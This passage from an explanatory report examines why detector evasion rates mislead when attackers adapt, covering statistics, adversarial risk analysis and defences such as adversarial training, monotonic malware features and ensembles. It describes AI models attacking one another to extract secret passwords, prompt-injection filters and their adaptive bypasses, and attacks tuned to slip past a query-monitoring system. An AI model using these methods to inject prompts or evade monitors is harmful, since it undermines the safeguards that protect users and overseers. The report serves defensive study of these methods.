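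Jain and colleagues tested whether more attempts help attackers learn or only give them more chances to get lucky. They reran three of the scenarios with attackers that could not see their earlier attempts or the defender's replies. These attackers also had 15 attempts, but won none of 36 contests, while attackers with a memory won 13 of 36. The sample is small, so the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10% for attackers without a memory, but learning clearly accounts for most of the gain.

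The result also depended heavily on the attacker. Across all defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 12.1% and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. A test using only GPT-5.4 would have found fewer than a third as many failures as one using only Opus. Jain and colleagues note that attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, so a low success rate may partly reflect these refusals.

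When reused, the text from 62 successful attacks worked on the same defender in 67% of trials and on a different defender in only 12%. A static test built from attacks on one system can therefore make another system look safe when nobody has yet tried to attack it.

The number of attacker wins also depended on the counting rule. The main rule gave 108 wins in 945 contests, including cases where a defender approved malicious code after the attacker had repaired it. A stricter rule that tried to exclude these cases gave 97. A looser rule, which counted any forbidden text in the defender's output, gave 152, but many of the extra wins came from defenders that repeated something the attacker had just written, which reveals no secret. In the abstract on the conference's website, Jain and colleagues give success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds, slightly higher than in their revised paper.

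The averages hid large differences between tasks. Opus had the lowest overall rate, but in a larger follow-up it revealed a secret password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. When the attacker invented better reviewer scores to get a research paper accepted, the attack succeeded 26 times out of 60 against Gemini and never against Opus. Opus's results on the other 20 tasks don't matter to an attacker who only wants the password.

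## Why can an evasion rate not be read as a probability?

An evasion rate is the share of attacks in some collection that got past a detector. It equals the next attack's chance of getting past only if that attack is, in effect, a random draw from the same collection. This is a reasonable assumption for some kinds of failure. If fog blinds a harbour camera on 5% of nights and boats arrive without regard to the weather, the camera will miss about 5% of them. But if a smuggler checks the forecast and sails only in fog, the camera will miss every trip. Adding a radar would not change how often fog occurs, but the smuggler may respond by using the road.

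The fog is a statistical risk, an uncertain event whose frequency does not depend on the defender's choices. The smuggler adds adversarial uncertainty, which comes from an opponent who learns about the defence and adapts to it.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a detector catches all 300 harmful items in a random sample from last year's. If its true miss rate is *p*, and the items are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean result is:

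chance of no misses in 300 trials = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A detector that misses 1% of items has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 items in a test, if the items are drawn independently. A higher miss rate makes that result less likely, so a statistician who sees no misses in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a miss is 3 divided by *n*.

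The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to items drawn the same way as the 300. Suppose that one spam message in 5,000 happens to contain both "meeting" and "regards", the two words that got a prize scam past the toy filter, and that the filter misses all such messages and no others. Its miss rate on random spam is 0.02%, far below the limit, and a random sample of 300 has a 94% chance of containing no such message. A spammer who discovers the two words can put them in every message. The miss rate on that spammer's messages then rises from 0.02% to 100%, although the filter has not changed.

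A bigger sample would help less than expected. With 15,000 random messages, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that gets through. But even a few misses in 15,000 would look like a good result, and the tester might well stop there.

### Trying until something works

Low miss rates also lose much of their value when the attacker can try many times. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the tries are independent, then:

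chance of at least one success in *n* tries = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A detector that misses 1 item in 1,000 would pass a 300-item test without a miss about 74% of the time, so the test cannot reliably distinguish it from a perfect one.

The table also understates the damage because it stops at the first success. A detector with a 0.1% miss rate lets through about five of 5,000 random items. But an attacker who finds a version that passes on the 1,000th try can send it another 4,000 times, and every copy may get through until someone retrains the detector. Other attackers can also copy it, as at least four did with the comment from the FRUITSHELL malware.

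Real attempts are rarely independent. Five thousand near-identical copies of a blocked file may all fail for the same reason, which would make the true chance of success much lower than 99.3%. An attacker who learns from each failure, as the attackers in Jain and colleagues' benchmark did, has a better chance than the formula gives.

The number of tries an attacker gets matters as much as the rate. A miss rate of 0.1% is excellent at a checkpoint where a failed attempt leads to arrest, since hardly anyone gets a second try. It is poor for a malware scanner that attackers can run on their own computers as many times as they like.

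### Two channels and one budget

The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty can also change what a defender should buy. Suppose harmful files reach a company through email and through uploads to its website, and the detector on each channel misses 20% of them. The company can afford to cut the miss rate to 2% on one channel or to 8% on both. In the past, 90% of harmful files came by email.

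| Choice | Misses on A | Misses on B | Overall, if 90% still use A | Overall, if attackers pick the weaker channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Upgrade A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 20% |
| Upgrade B | 20% | 2% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Split the money | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

If the files keep arriving as before, upgrading email is clearly best. It leaves 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% of them undetected, compared with 8% if the company splits the money. But attackers who find out which channel is weaker will move to the website and get 20% of their files through, as they did before the company spent anything. Splitting the money is better against these attackers because it lets only 8% of their files through.

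The 90% figure may be accurate, but it measures what attackers did when both channels were equally weak. Upgrading one channel removes their reason to keep doing it.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out the general form of this problem for a defender with many sites to protect. In their model, each unit of money reduces the harm at a site by a fixed amount. The best policy under probabilistic risk is to concentrate on the priority sites where money has the most effect, but under strategic risk, where an opponent chooses the target, it is to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. This is because, as in the table, while one site is weaker than the rest, money spent elsewhere does not affect what a well-informed attacker can do. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money among sites in proportion.

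### A formula from reactor safety

A dispute over American counterterrorism turned on the same distinction. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress urged the new Department of Homeland Security to work with the national laboratories on assessing threats. The laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. In its simplest form:

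risk = P(attack) × P(success, if attacked) × harm from a successful attack

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, calling the expected harm a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally in this respect from natural disasters or engineering failures. The argument has some merit. A forecaster gives a probability of rain because she doesn't know whether it will rain, and an analyst can give a probability of an attack for the same reason.

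In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) granted in reply that the logic seems impeccable for a person deciding alone, but objected that attackers act on what *they* know, which may include the assessment itself.

In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker reads the ranking, skips the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, skips the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. The estimate is self-defeating, since the attacks ranked most likely will never happen. In another example, the attacker doesn't know what will work and attempts whichever attack the defender's experts ranked most likely to succeed. This estimate is self-fulfilling, and would be even if the experts had ranked the attacks at random. The experts might produce identical rankings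 in both cases, so ranking the attacks more carefully would not tell them which case they were in.

Publishing a report on a detector can also make its evasion rate out of date. If a company announces which evasion its product handles worst, more attackers may choose that one, and attacks may then succeed more often than the published rate. If the company then fixes the fault, they may succeed less often.

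Brown and Cox also note that the probability of success "if attacked" depends on the attacker's patience. Someone who waits for good odds will succeed more often than someone who attacks at once. An attacker with a copy of Cylance's product could be just as patient, testing files against it first and launching only those that passed.

### What the attacker might find out

Brown and Cox argue that keeping an assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do their own research. In their main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and both sides know this. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

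On those figures the attacker will choose B, so the defender should apparently prepare for B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which works 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- preparing only for B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- preparing for both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

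The attacker in this example never reacts to the defence. The defender's best choice changes only because, by the day of the attack, the attacker will know something the defender doesn't know now.

Whether it changes depends on how much the attacker can learn. If research would move the estimate for B only to 40% or 80%, and the one for A only to 25% or 35%, then B stays ahead whatever the attacker finds, and preparing only for B is right after all. In a third case, the attacker can find out for certain whether each plan would work, and prefers A if both would. The same figures give these expected deaths:

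| Preparation | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy for A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy for B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Light for both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox consider the third case the safest for the defender, since there is a 28% chance that neither plan would work and the attacker does not attack. Fewer attacks take place, but the chance of a *successful* attack is 72%, the same as when the attacker can research only B, and higher than the 60% when research is no use. The chance of a successful attack is probably more relevant to detectors, because an attacker with a copy of the product launches fewer failed attacks without succeeding any less often.

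### When past attacks point the wrong way

Defenders often estimate their weak spots from records of earlier attacks. Brown and Cox made up a set of records to show how wrong these estimates can be.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

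B is the easier attack for both groups. A's overall success rate, shown in the last row, is four times B's only because the elite attackers nearly always chose A. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that A is the bigger danger and spend the money on defences against it. If those defences drive everyone to B, the success rate of each group roughly doubles.

The numbers are artificial, but differences in who was attacking probably also explain the odd success rates in Nasr and colleagues' public contest. An evasion rate describes a detector together with a group of attackers, and that group may change.

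### Planning for the worst case

If nobody can say which attack will come, the defender can choose the plan whose worst outcome is the least bad. In symbols, with *L*(*d*, *a*) for the loss when the defender chooses *d* and the attacker chooses *a*:

choose the *d* that gives the smallest value of: max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*)

In the two-channel example, this means splitting the money, which lowers the worst outcome from 20% to 8%. Brown and Cox recommend a version called robust optimisation. The defender lists the sets of attack probabilities consistent with what is known, calculates each plan's expected loss under each set, and picks the plan whose maximum expected loss is lowest. In the table of expected deaths, that plan is light preparation for both attacks, with a maximum of 144,000. The defender doesn't need to estimate how likely the attacker is to have done the research.

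A worst case is always the worst within a particular set of possible attacks. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) makes this explicit by defining adversarial risk relative to a specified set of attacker actions. It then derives limits on that risk that hold with a chosen level of confidence. A version of the 300-trial test can therefore still be used when there is an attacker. If testers try every change on a list against 300 random malicious files and none gets through, they can say with 95% confidence that those changes would work on fewer than about 1% of such files. They learn nothing about changes that aren't on the list. The remaining 1% may also be enough for an attacker who can choose the file as well as the change.

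### Putting probabilities on the opponent's reasoning

Adversarial risk analysis, the main alternative to planning for the worst, combines statistical risk analysis with game theory. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks set it out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The statistician David Banks had served on a National Academies panel that reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk methods, as he recounts in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*.

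The defender looks at the decision from the attacker's side and assigns probabilities to whatever the defender doesn't know about it. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, gives a small example that could describe a company and a cybercriminal. The criminal values a failed attack at 0, a successful one at 1, and not attacking at some number *u* in between. The criminal attacks if the chance of success seems higher than *u*.

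The company doesn't know *u*, but thinks low values more likely than high ones, with an average of one third. It thinks the criminal would put the chance of success somewhere between 50% and 100% if the company has no defence, and between 10% and 40% if it has one. A computer then draws a million imaginary criminals from these ranges and counts how many would attack. The answer is 92% if the company is undefended and 43% if it is defended. The company can multiply these figures by its losses and compare them with the price of the defence. In general:

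P(attack *a*, given defence *d*) = share of simulated attackers for whom *a* is the best choice against *d*

The probability of an attack is a result of the calculation, and it changes with the defence. An analyst who put a fixed probability into the reactor-safety formula would miss the defence's deterrent effect.

In an earlier paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002) used a cruder rule that made each attack's probability proportional to American experts' estimates of its expected value to the terrorists. If two attacks had equal payoffs and success chances of 30% and 60%, they would get probabilities of one third and two thirds. They explained that if they had known the terrorists' preferences with certainty, they would have given the better attack a probability of one, so the rule represents the analysts' uncertainty about those preferences.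 But in this example the rule gives the worse attack a probability of one third however much the analysts know.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) separate three things that a defender, such as someone running a spam filter, is unsure about. First, she doesn't know how many readers will respond to a message that gets through, which is ordinary statistical risk. Second, she doesn't know what the spammer wants and believes, or what resources the spammer has. Third, she doesn't know how the spammer makes decisions. Some spammers may just repeat what they did last week. Others may work out the best reply to a filter that they assume won't change, and a few may expect the filter's designers to anticipate this. In principle such reasoning can go on forever, but Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond the second step.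 The defender can give each type of spammer a probability, such as one third, and average over the types.

Standard game theory avoids much of this by assuming common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs and knows that the other knows. Dalvi and colleagues made this assumption in their 2004 game between filter and spammer, but it is hard to defend when both sides are trying to conceal things. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) cites Brown and Cox for the opposite fault in conventional risk analysis, which leaves out the opponent's thinking. It presents adversarial risk analysis as a remedy for both faults.

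### A filter that allows for the spammer

In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) tested the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails, each described by which of 54 words it contains. The simulated spammer could add at most one word to an email.

Suppose the filter receives a message with the words "prize", "click" and "meeting". An ordinary naive Bayes filter asks how common that combination is in spam. The new filter also considers that the message may have started as "prize, click", and estimates how likely a spammer would be to add "meeting" to it:

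evidence for spam = P(spam) × sum over possible originals *x* of [ P(spammer turns *x* into this message) × P(*x* | spam) ]

It compares this with the evidence for legitimate mail, taking into account how costly each kind of error is.

According to *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020), adding one word to spam cut the ordinary filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% and raised the share of spam it missed from 19% to 50%. The new filter's accuracy stayed above 90%, higher than the ordinary filter's on unaltered mail. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The new filter is designed on the assumption that almost every spammer will add a word, so it is less likely to flag a message that shows no sign of one. That would presumably make it worse at catching spam from those who don't add a word.

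Naveiro and colleagues then gave the spammer beliefs about the filter that differed from those their model assumed, and compared the new filter with a game-theoretic one that treats its assumptions about those beliefs as certain. When the assumptions were nearly right, the two did about equally well, and the new filter did slightly worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. As the assumptions became more wrong, the game-theoretic filter fell behind the new one, which stayed at 87% accuracy or better. In all these tests, however, the spammer's beliefs varied around the assumed values, and the spammer was still a program with the goals their model assumed.

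The method also takes a lot of computation. A spammer who could change any of the 54 words could produce about 18 quadrillion different messages, so the filter has to limit the attacks it considers or examine a sample of them. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) describes the same exponential growth in other applications, which is worse because the defender has to model the opponent's decision as well as her own.

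### Do worst cases exaggerate real attackers?

Banks and colleagues complain that game theory tends to produce "pessimistic and expensive solutions" because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damage possible. Opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating than that. Evidence on phishing supports this, since the pages that confused a commercial detector in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample mostly used blurred logos and other old tricks.

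The two-channel example shows what unnecessary pessimism costs. Suppose that a share *s* of the harmful files comes from attackers who find the weaker channel, and the rest arrive as before, 90% of them by email. Upgrading email then leaves this share undetected:

3.8% × (1 − *s*) + 20% × *s*

This is lower than 8% as long as *s* is below about 26%. If only a tenth of the files come from attackers who choose, a company that upgrades email would miss 5.4% of files, and one that splits its money to guard against those attackers would miss nearly 50% more.

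But *s* may not stay at a tenth. Attackers who switch to the website get a fifth of their files through, while those who still use email get hardly any through. The email users therefore have a strong incentive to copy the others or buy a tool from one of them, so the upgrade itself pushes *s* up. How fast this happens depends on how easily attackers can see what works for others, which differs a great deal between spam and espionage, for example.

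Preparing for a range of attackers can also work better than preparing for one. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, report that a neural network trained on a varied mix of attacks classified 70% of handwritten digits correctly under a strong attack, compared with 14% for one trained on a single kind. The second network was trained only on a weak, one-step attack, so the result supports training on varied attacks but provides little evidence against planning for a true worst case.

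The objection is strongest when the defender can recover from a failure. A mail provider that misjudges spammers can retrain its filter the same day, so it can reasonably plan for the attackers it actually sees. The objection is weaker for a government estimating whether its missile launchers would survive a first strike, because it could not correct the estimate after the attack.

### Are the probabilities guesswork?

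Critics of adversarial risk analysis can point out that it requires someone to specify the attacker's aims, beliefs and habits of thought, which a competent attacker hides. Brown and Cox cite research published in 2005 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the claim that experts predict the actions of foreign states and leaders slightly worse than random guessing. Ríos Insua and colleagues cite a later book by Tetlock, in which breaking a hard question into easier ones is a key strategy of the best forecasters. Their method does this by asking experts about the attacker's costs and chances instead of directly about how likely an attack is.

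The paper also uses a simulation to argue for assembling estimates from parts. Estimates that experts gave directly had a variance of about 0.056, while the assembled ones had a variance of about 0.00002, over two thousand times smaller. But the two variances measure different things. For the direct estimates, the simulation assumed that the experts' answers could fall almost anywhere. For the assembled ones, it fixed the assumptions about the attacker and repeated the computer's random draws, 10,000 at a time. A variance of 0.00002 is the sampling error to expect from 10,000 draws, and a million draws would make it a hundred times smaller. It would be equally small if the experts were completely wrong about the attacker.

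A better defence is that many decisions don't need exact probabilities. The company with two channels only has to judge whether more or less than about a quarter of its harmful files will come from attackers who choose. If its experts' guesses range from 40% to 80%, the experts all still recommend splitting the money. If the guesses range from 10% to 50%, the company has to find out whether the true share is above or below that threshold. Brown and Cox similarly say that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. They don't consider it impossible to model what an attacker may learn, but they object to experts assigning a probability to an attack without doing so. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, from March 2026, goes further and models a network defender who doesn't know where the intruder believes the defences are, and who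 places them to do well on average over many possible beliefs.

Defenders can also try to learn about attackers from their attacks. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by what the attacker knows about the target, can change and wants. They prove that for simple linear models, an attack never determines all three. Even if the defender knows two of them, some version of the third will explain any attack. For instance, a spammer who adds only one word may be unable to add more, or may believe that one is enough.

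Choi and colleagues then used a program to find hypothetical attackers that would have behaved like the observed ones, and built defences against them. The hypothetical attackers often differed from the real ones, but the defences still achieved about 90–100% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the attacker. A defender may not need to know why an attacker acts, as long as the attacker keeps acting the same way.

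The defender in the experiment had the advantage of knowing the general form of the attacker's reasoning and seeing each attack next to the original item. Defenders outside the laboratory mostly see only the altered item, and only if they catch it. The attackers they reconstruct will therefore tend to resemble the ones whose evasions failed.

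## What makes a detector harder to evade?

No known method stops an informed attacker entirely. Some methods make each evasion take more effort, while others only stop the attacks their designers had in mind. Both kinds can score equally well in a test that uses old attacks, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which the attacker adapted to the defence.

### Anticipating the attacker's best response

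Dalvi and colleagues turned their 2004 game between filter and spammer into a working filter. It first calculates which changes would get each spam message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter with the least effort. It then classifies each incoming message as if spammers had made those changes, taking into account what the message might have looked like before.

Suppose that of 10,000 past spam messages, 400 contained "prize" and "click" but not "meeting" or "regards", and seven contained all four words. Of 10,000 legitimate messages, one contained all four. When a new message with all four words arrives, the ordinary toy filter compares seven with one and lets it through, because seven to one is just below the 7.4 to one needed to flag a message. The new filter also counts the other 400 spam messages, on the assumption that their senders will add "meeting" and "regards" as the easiest way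 to avoid being flagged. It compares 407 with one and flags the message. It also flags the school secretary's message about the prize-giving, which has the same four words.

In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the new filter greatly outperformed an ordinary one, but the simulated spammers planned only against the ordinary filter. A spammer who expected the new one could replace "click" instead of adding polite words. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* describes a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker sees the finished detector before responding. The defender must then pick the detector that does best after the attacker's response. A later filter by Naveiro and colleagues needs less exact knowledge of the spammer, but it too covers only the changes its designers thought to include.

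### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't require a theory of how the attacker thinks. A program attacks the detector throughout training, and the detector learns from the evasive items. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, state the aim in a formula that amounts to:

min over *φ* of the average over *i* of [ max over *δ*ᵢ, with ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε*, of *L*(*h*ᵩ(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ]

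- *x*ᵢ is the list of feature values for training item *i*, and *y*ᵢ is its correct label.
- *δ*ᵢ is the attacker's change to those values, and *ε* is the largest change allowed.
- *h*ᵩ is the detector, and *φ* stands for its weights.
- *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the detector's answer gets further from the correct label.
- "max" finds the allowed change that does the most damage to each item, and "min" finds the weights that keep the average damage lowest.

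Suppose one set of weights gives an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered items and 2.0 on the worst altered ones, while another gives 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary training would select the first set. Adversarial training would select the second, even though that detector makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured this trade-off on a classifier of small colour photographs. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 91.69% to 87.76%. With 5,000 tests per image, one attack succeeded every time on both versions, but it needed changes about 80% larger on the adversarially trained one.

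No program can search every possible change, so designers train the detector on whatever attack is practical to run. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) show in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that the choice of attack matters a lot. Their detector converts each Windows program into an image, which it then classifies. One attack used full knowledge of the detector to shift all the pixels slightly, without checking whether any working program could produce the result. Another rewrote real programs with access only to the detector's score. The table gives average attack success rates.

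| What the detector trained on | Pixel attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 13% |
| Pixel attacks | as low as 3.2% | no consistent improvement |
| Rewritten programs | 100% | 5.1% |

Both attacks were adaptive because they ran against the hardened detectors. Training on one attack protected against that attack but not reliably against the other. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the best detector trained on small pixel changes missed 70% of files when the changes were four times as large. Training on the larger changes cut the miss rate to 9%, but detectors trained this way caught 10–16% less unaltered malware.

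Li and colleagues counted only files that all nine versions of the detector had caught before the attack. These were probably the easiest to detect, so the success rates may be lower than they would be for malware in general. The same rewriting attack succeeded over 90% of the time against a detector that reads a program's bytes directly, so the 13% success rate against the undefended detector doesn't show that rewriting is a weak attack.

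### Two defences trained against informed attackers

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a filter against prompt injection that checks one sentence at a time. The filter creates an embedding of the user's request together with the document, removes a sentence, and measures how much the embedding changes. Removing a sentence about sending money changes the embedding differently in a banking task than in a travel booking. The filter deletes suspicious sentences before the AI agent reads the document.

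Liu and colleagues first tested the filter without adversarial training. The adaptive attack repeatedly rewrote its text based on the defended agent's behavior. These are the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, tested on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used.

| Filter | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
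| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' filter | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks, the new filter let through 3.5% of static attacks and 8.6% of adaptive ones.

The 8.0% may be optimistic, because this adaptive attack was not especially strong. It did worse than the static attack when there was no filter. It got past PIGuard 26.7% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search got past it 71% of the time, though on a different agent.

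Adversarial training lowered the success rate further. Liu and colleagues used a dial, *α*, to set how much of the training consisted of altered attacks:

training loss = *α* × loss on altered items + (1 − *α*) × loss on original items

At some settings, no adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed only modestly fewer tasks. The best setting depended on the type of task. In banking tasks, the agent did almost as much useful work with the extra security, but in tasks on the software site GitHub, it did much less for a small gain in security.

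Changing the embeddings directly during training worked nearly as well as having a language model paraphrase the attacks. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that training on altered numbers did not protect against rewritten programs. A paraphrase probably shifts many of an embedding's numbers a little, as the artificial changes do, whereas the rewriting attack changed only a few parts of the program's image.

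Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, left an image classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. They trained it on altered images that fooled the classifier, were hard for the verifier itself, and produced internal activity typical of the wrong class, which they call that class's "signature". In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability.

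The attacks targeted the classifier and verifier together. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, 51–57% of the altered images got past the verifier, compared with 97–100% for four older kinds of detector when attacks were aimed at each one. An attack that used a different measure of the size of its changes, and was not used to train the verifier, got past it about 95% of the time on two of the three image collections.

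Nearly all the improvement came from adversarial training. In one comparison, 99.8% of the altered images got through without it and 53.8% with it. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on ordinary images but slightly easier to evade.

### Features that are costly to change

In the earlier phishing page example, the lowest-cost evasion combined change B (rewording the title) with change C (replacing the images), at a total cost of 3. If the detector stops using the title's wording, B no longer lowers the score. C alone isn't enough, so the attacker has to make change A (moving the page to a long-established web address), which costs 9. Ruling out A instead would not have raised the attacker's cost, because the attacker wasn't using it.

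The detector also loses any help the title gave in catching ordinary phishing. One overlooked feature can undo the added protection, as the security certificate did in Allagan and colleagues' experiment.

Attackers usually find it easier to add content than to remove it. A monotonic classifier is a detector whose score cannot fall when content is added. For two lists of feature values *x* and *x*′:

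if every value in *x*′ is at least as high as in *x*, then *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*)

In the toy spam filter, this would rule out negative weights. "Meeting" and "regards" would have no effect on the score, so a message with "prize" and "click" would score 4.0 even if it also contained those words, and so would the secretary's message. A monotonic filter has to ignore signs that a message is legitimate, even though they are useful to an ordinary filter.

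The rule protects a detector only if the attacker can't lower the feature values. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they had picked as hard to reduce, such as the number of functions a program imports. They ran eight existing attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. "Withstood" is the share of files that none of the attacks got past the detector. A random forest is a group of decision trees that vote.

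| Detector | AUC, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Withstood, 40 features | Withstood, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |

On EMBER, the monotonic network was easier to evade than the ordinary one. Many EMBER features are proportions, and an attacker can lower the proportion of one character in a file by adding other characters.

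Gimenez and colleagues' own design, ERDALT, is designed to learn features whose values attackers can't lower. If an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of altered files, then passes them to a monotonic network. On EMBER, it withstood attacks on 96.0% of files and had an AUC of 93.0%, both higher than the plain network's results.

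Gimenez and colleagues got even better results in the same paper with a simpler method. They dropped every feature that the example attacks had lowered and trained a random forest on the rest. Its AUC was 95.2%, and no attack succeeded against it.

The attacks could test files against each detector, but none was designed to exploit ERDALT, which had been trained on 1,033 altered files. The results therefore show good protection against known methods. The paper measures detection only by AUC, so it doesn't show how the protection affects the false alarm rate.

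### Combining detectors

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses five neural networks to detect hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. A language model first rewrites each post several times, keeping its meaning. All five networks score the post and the rewrites, and the system averages the scores. An odd spelling that fools one network is unlikely to survive the rewriting and fool the others too.

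With equal weights, they prove that:

chance of a correct answer ≥ 1 − (*σ*₁² + … + *σ*ₘ²) / [ (*N* + 1) × *M*² × *δ*² ]

*M* is the number of networks and *N* the number of rewrites. Each *σ*² measures how much one network's score varies between posts with the same meaning, and *δ* is the distance from the average score to the threshold. If every *σ*² is 0.04 and *δ* is 0.2, the formula gives no guarantee for one network and no rewrites, but it guarantees a correct answer at least 98% of the time for five networks and nine rewrites.

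But averaging reduces errors this much only if they are largely independent. If the five networks have all learned the same mistaken pattern, they will be wrong together. Nasr and colleagues exploited this in their attack on Gmail's file checker.

Chai and colleagues tested their system on rumours, using four published attacks. The most successful attack got 74.95% of posts past a single ordinary network and 63.41% past one with adversarial training. It got 31.91% past a single network with rewriting, and 19.68% past five networks with rewriting.

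The full system, called ARHOCD, adds adversarial training and learns how much weight to give each score. Three attacks it had trained on succeeded 10.59% of the time, and a fourth that it had not seen succeeded 13.16% of the time. The extra networks helped most against the unseen attack. Without them, a single network missed 30.67% of the posts from that attack and 14.88% of the posts from the other three.

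Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the detector, but none of the four attacks was built to defeat this defence. An adaptive attacker would look for wording that still evades the detector after rewriting. A coded insult might work if the language model rewrote it literally and lost the hidden meaning. The defence also takes a lot of computation, because every post must be rewritten several times and each network must score every rewrite.

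Combining works best when the detectors measure different things, as the camera and radar did at Reifschneider's port.

### Choosing a detector at random

A defender can also choose a detector at random for each item, so that the attacker can't prepare for a particular one. Suppose there are three detectors, and a spam message gets past two of them. Each copy of the message has a two in three chance of passing, so if the spammer sends four, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets through. The defender could stop every copy by running all three detectors on each message and blocking it if any one flags it. But if each detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and they err independently, the overall rate would rise to about 3%.

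Attackers can also average over a detector's random choices, as Carlini and Wagner in effect did when they evaded a detector that randomly switched off parts of a network. Randomness is more useful when an attacker gets only a few attempts, or when a secret key fixes the choice, as in Gmail's file checker.

### Watching for probing

An attacker who learns from a detector's answers has to submit many similar items. A monitor can check for this similarity, which limits on the number of tests don't take into account. Blacklight, a monitor for image classifiers, stores a compact fingerprint of each submission and reacts when a new one is too close to an earlier one. It compares submissions regardless of who sent them, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

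Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested Blacklight against two attacks, first in their ordinary form and then after a learning program had tuned them to succeed without triggering the monitor. They also built their own monitor, which learned when to give false answers to suspicious submissions, since refusing them would have alerted the attacker. The table shows the attacks' success rates within 5,000 tests.

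| Monitor | Random search, ordinary | Random search, adapted | Slope-estimating attack, ordinary | Slope-estimating attack, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blacklight | 0% | 98% | 15% | 78% |
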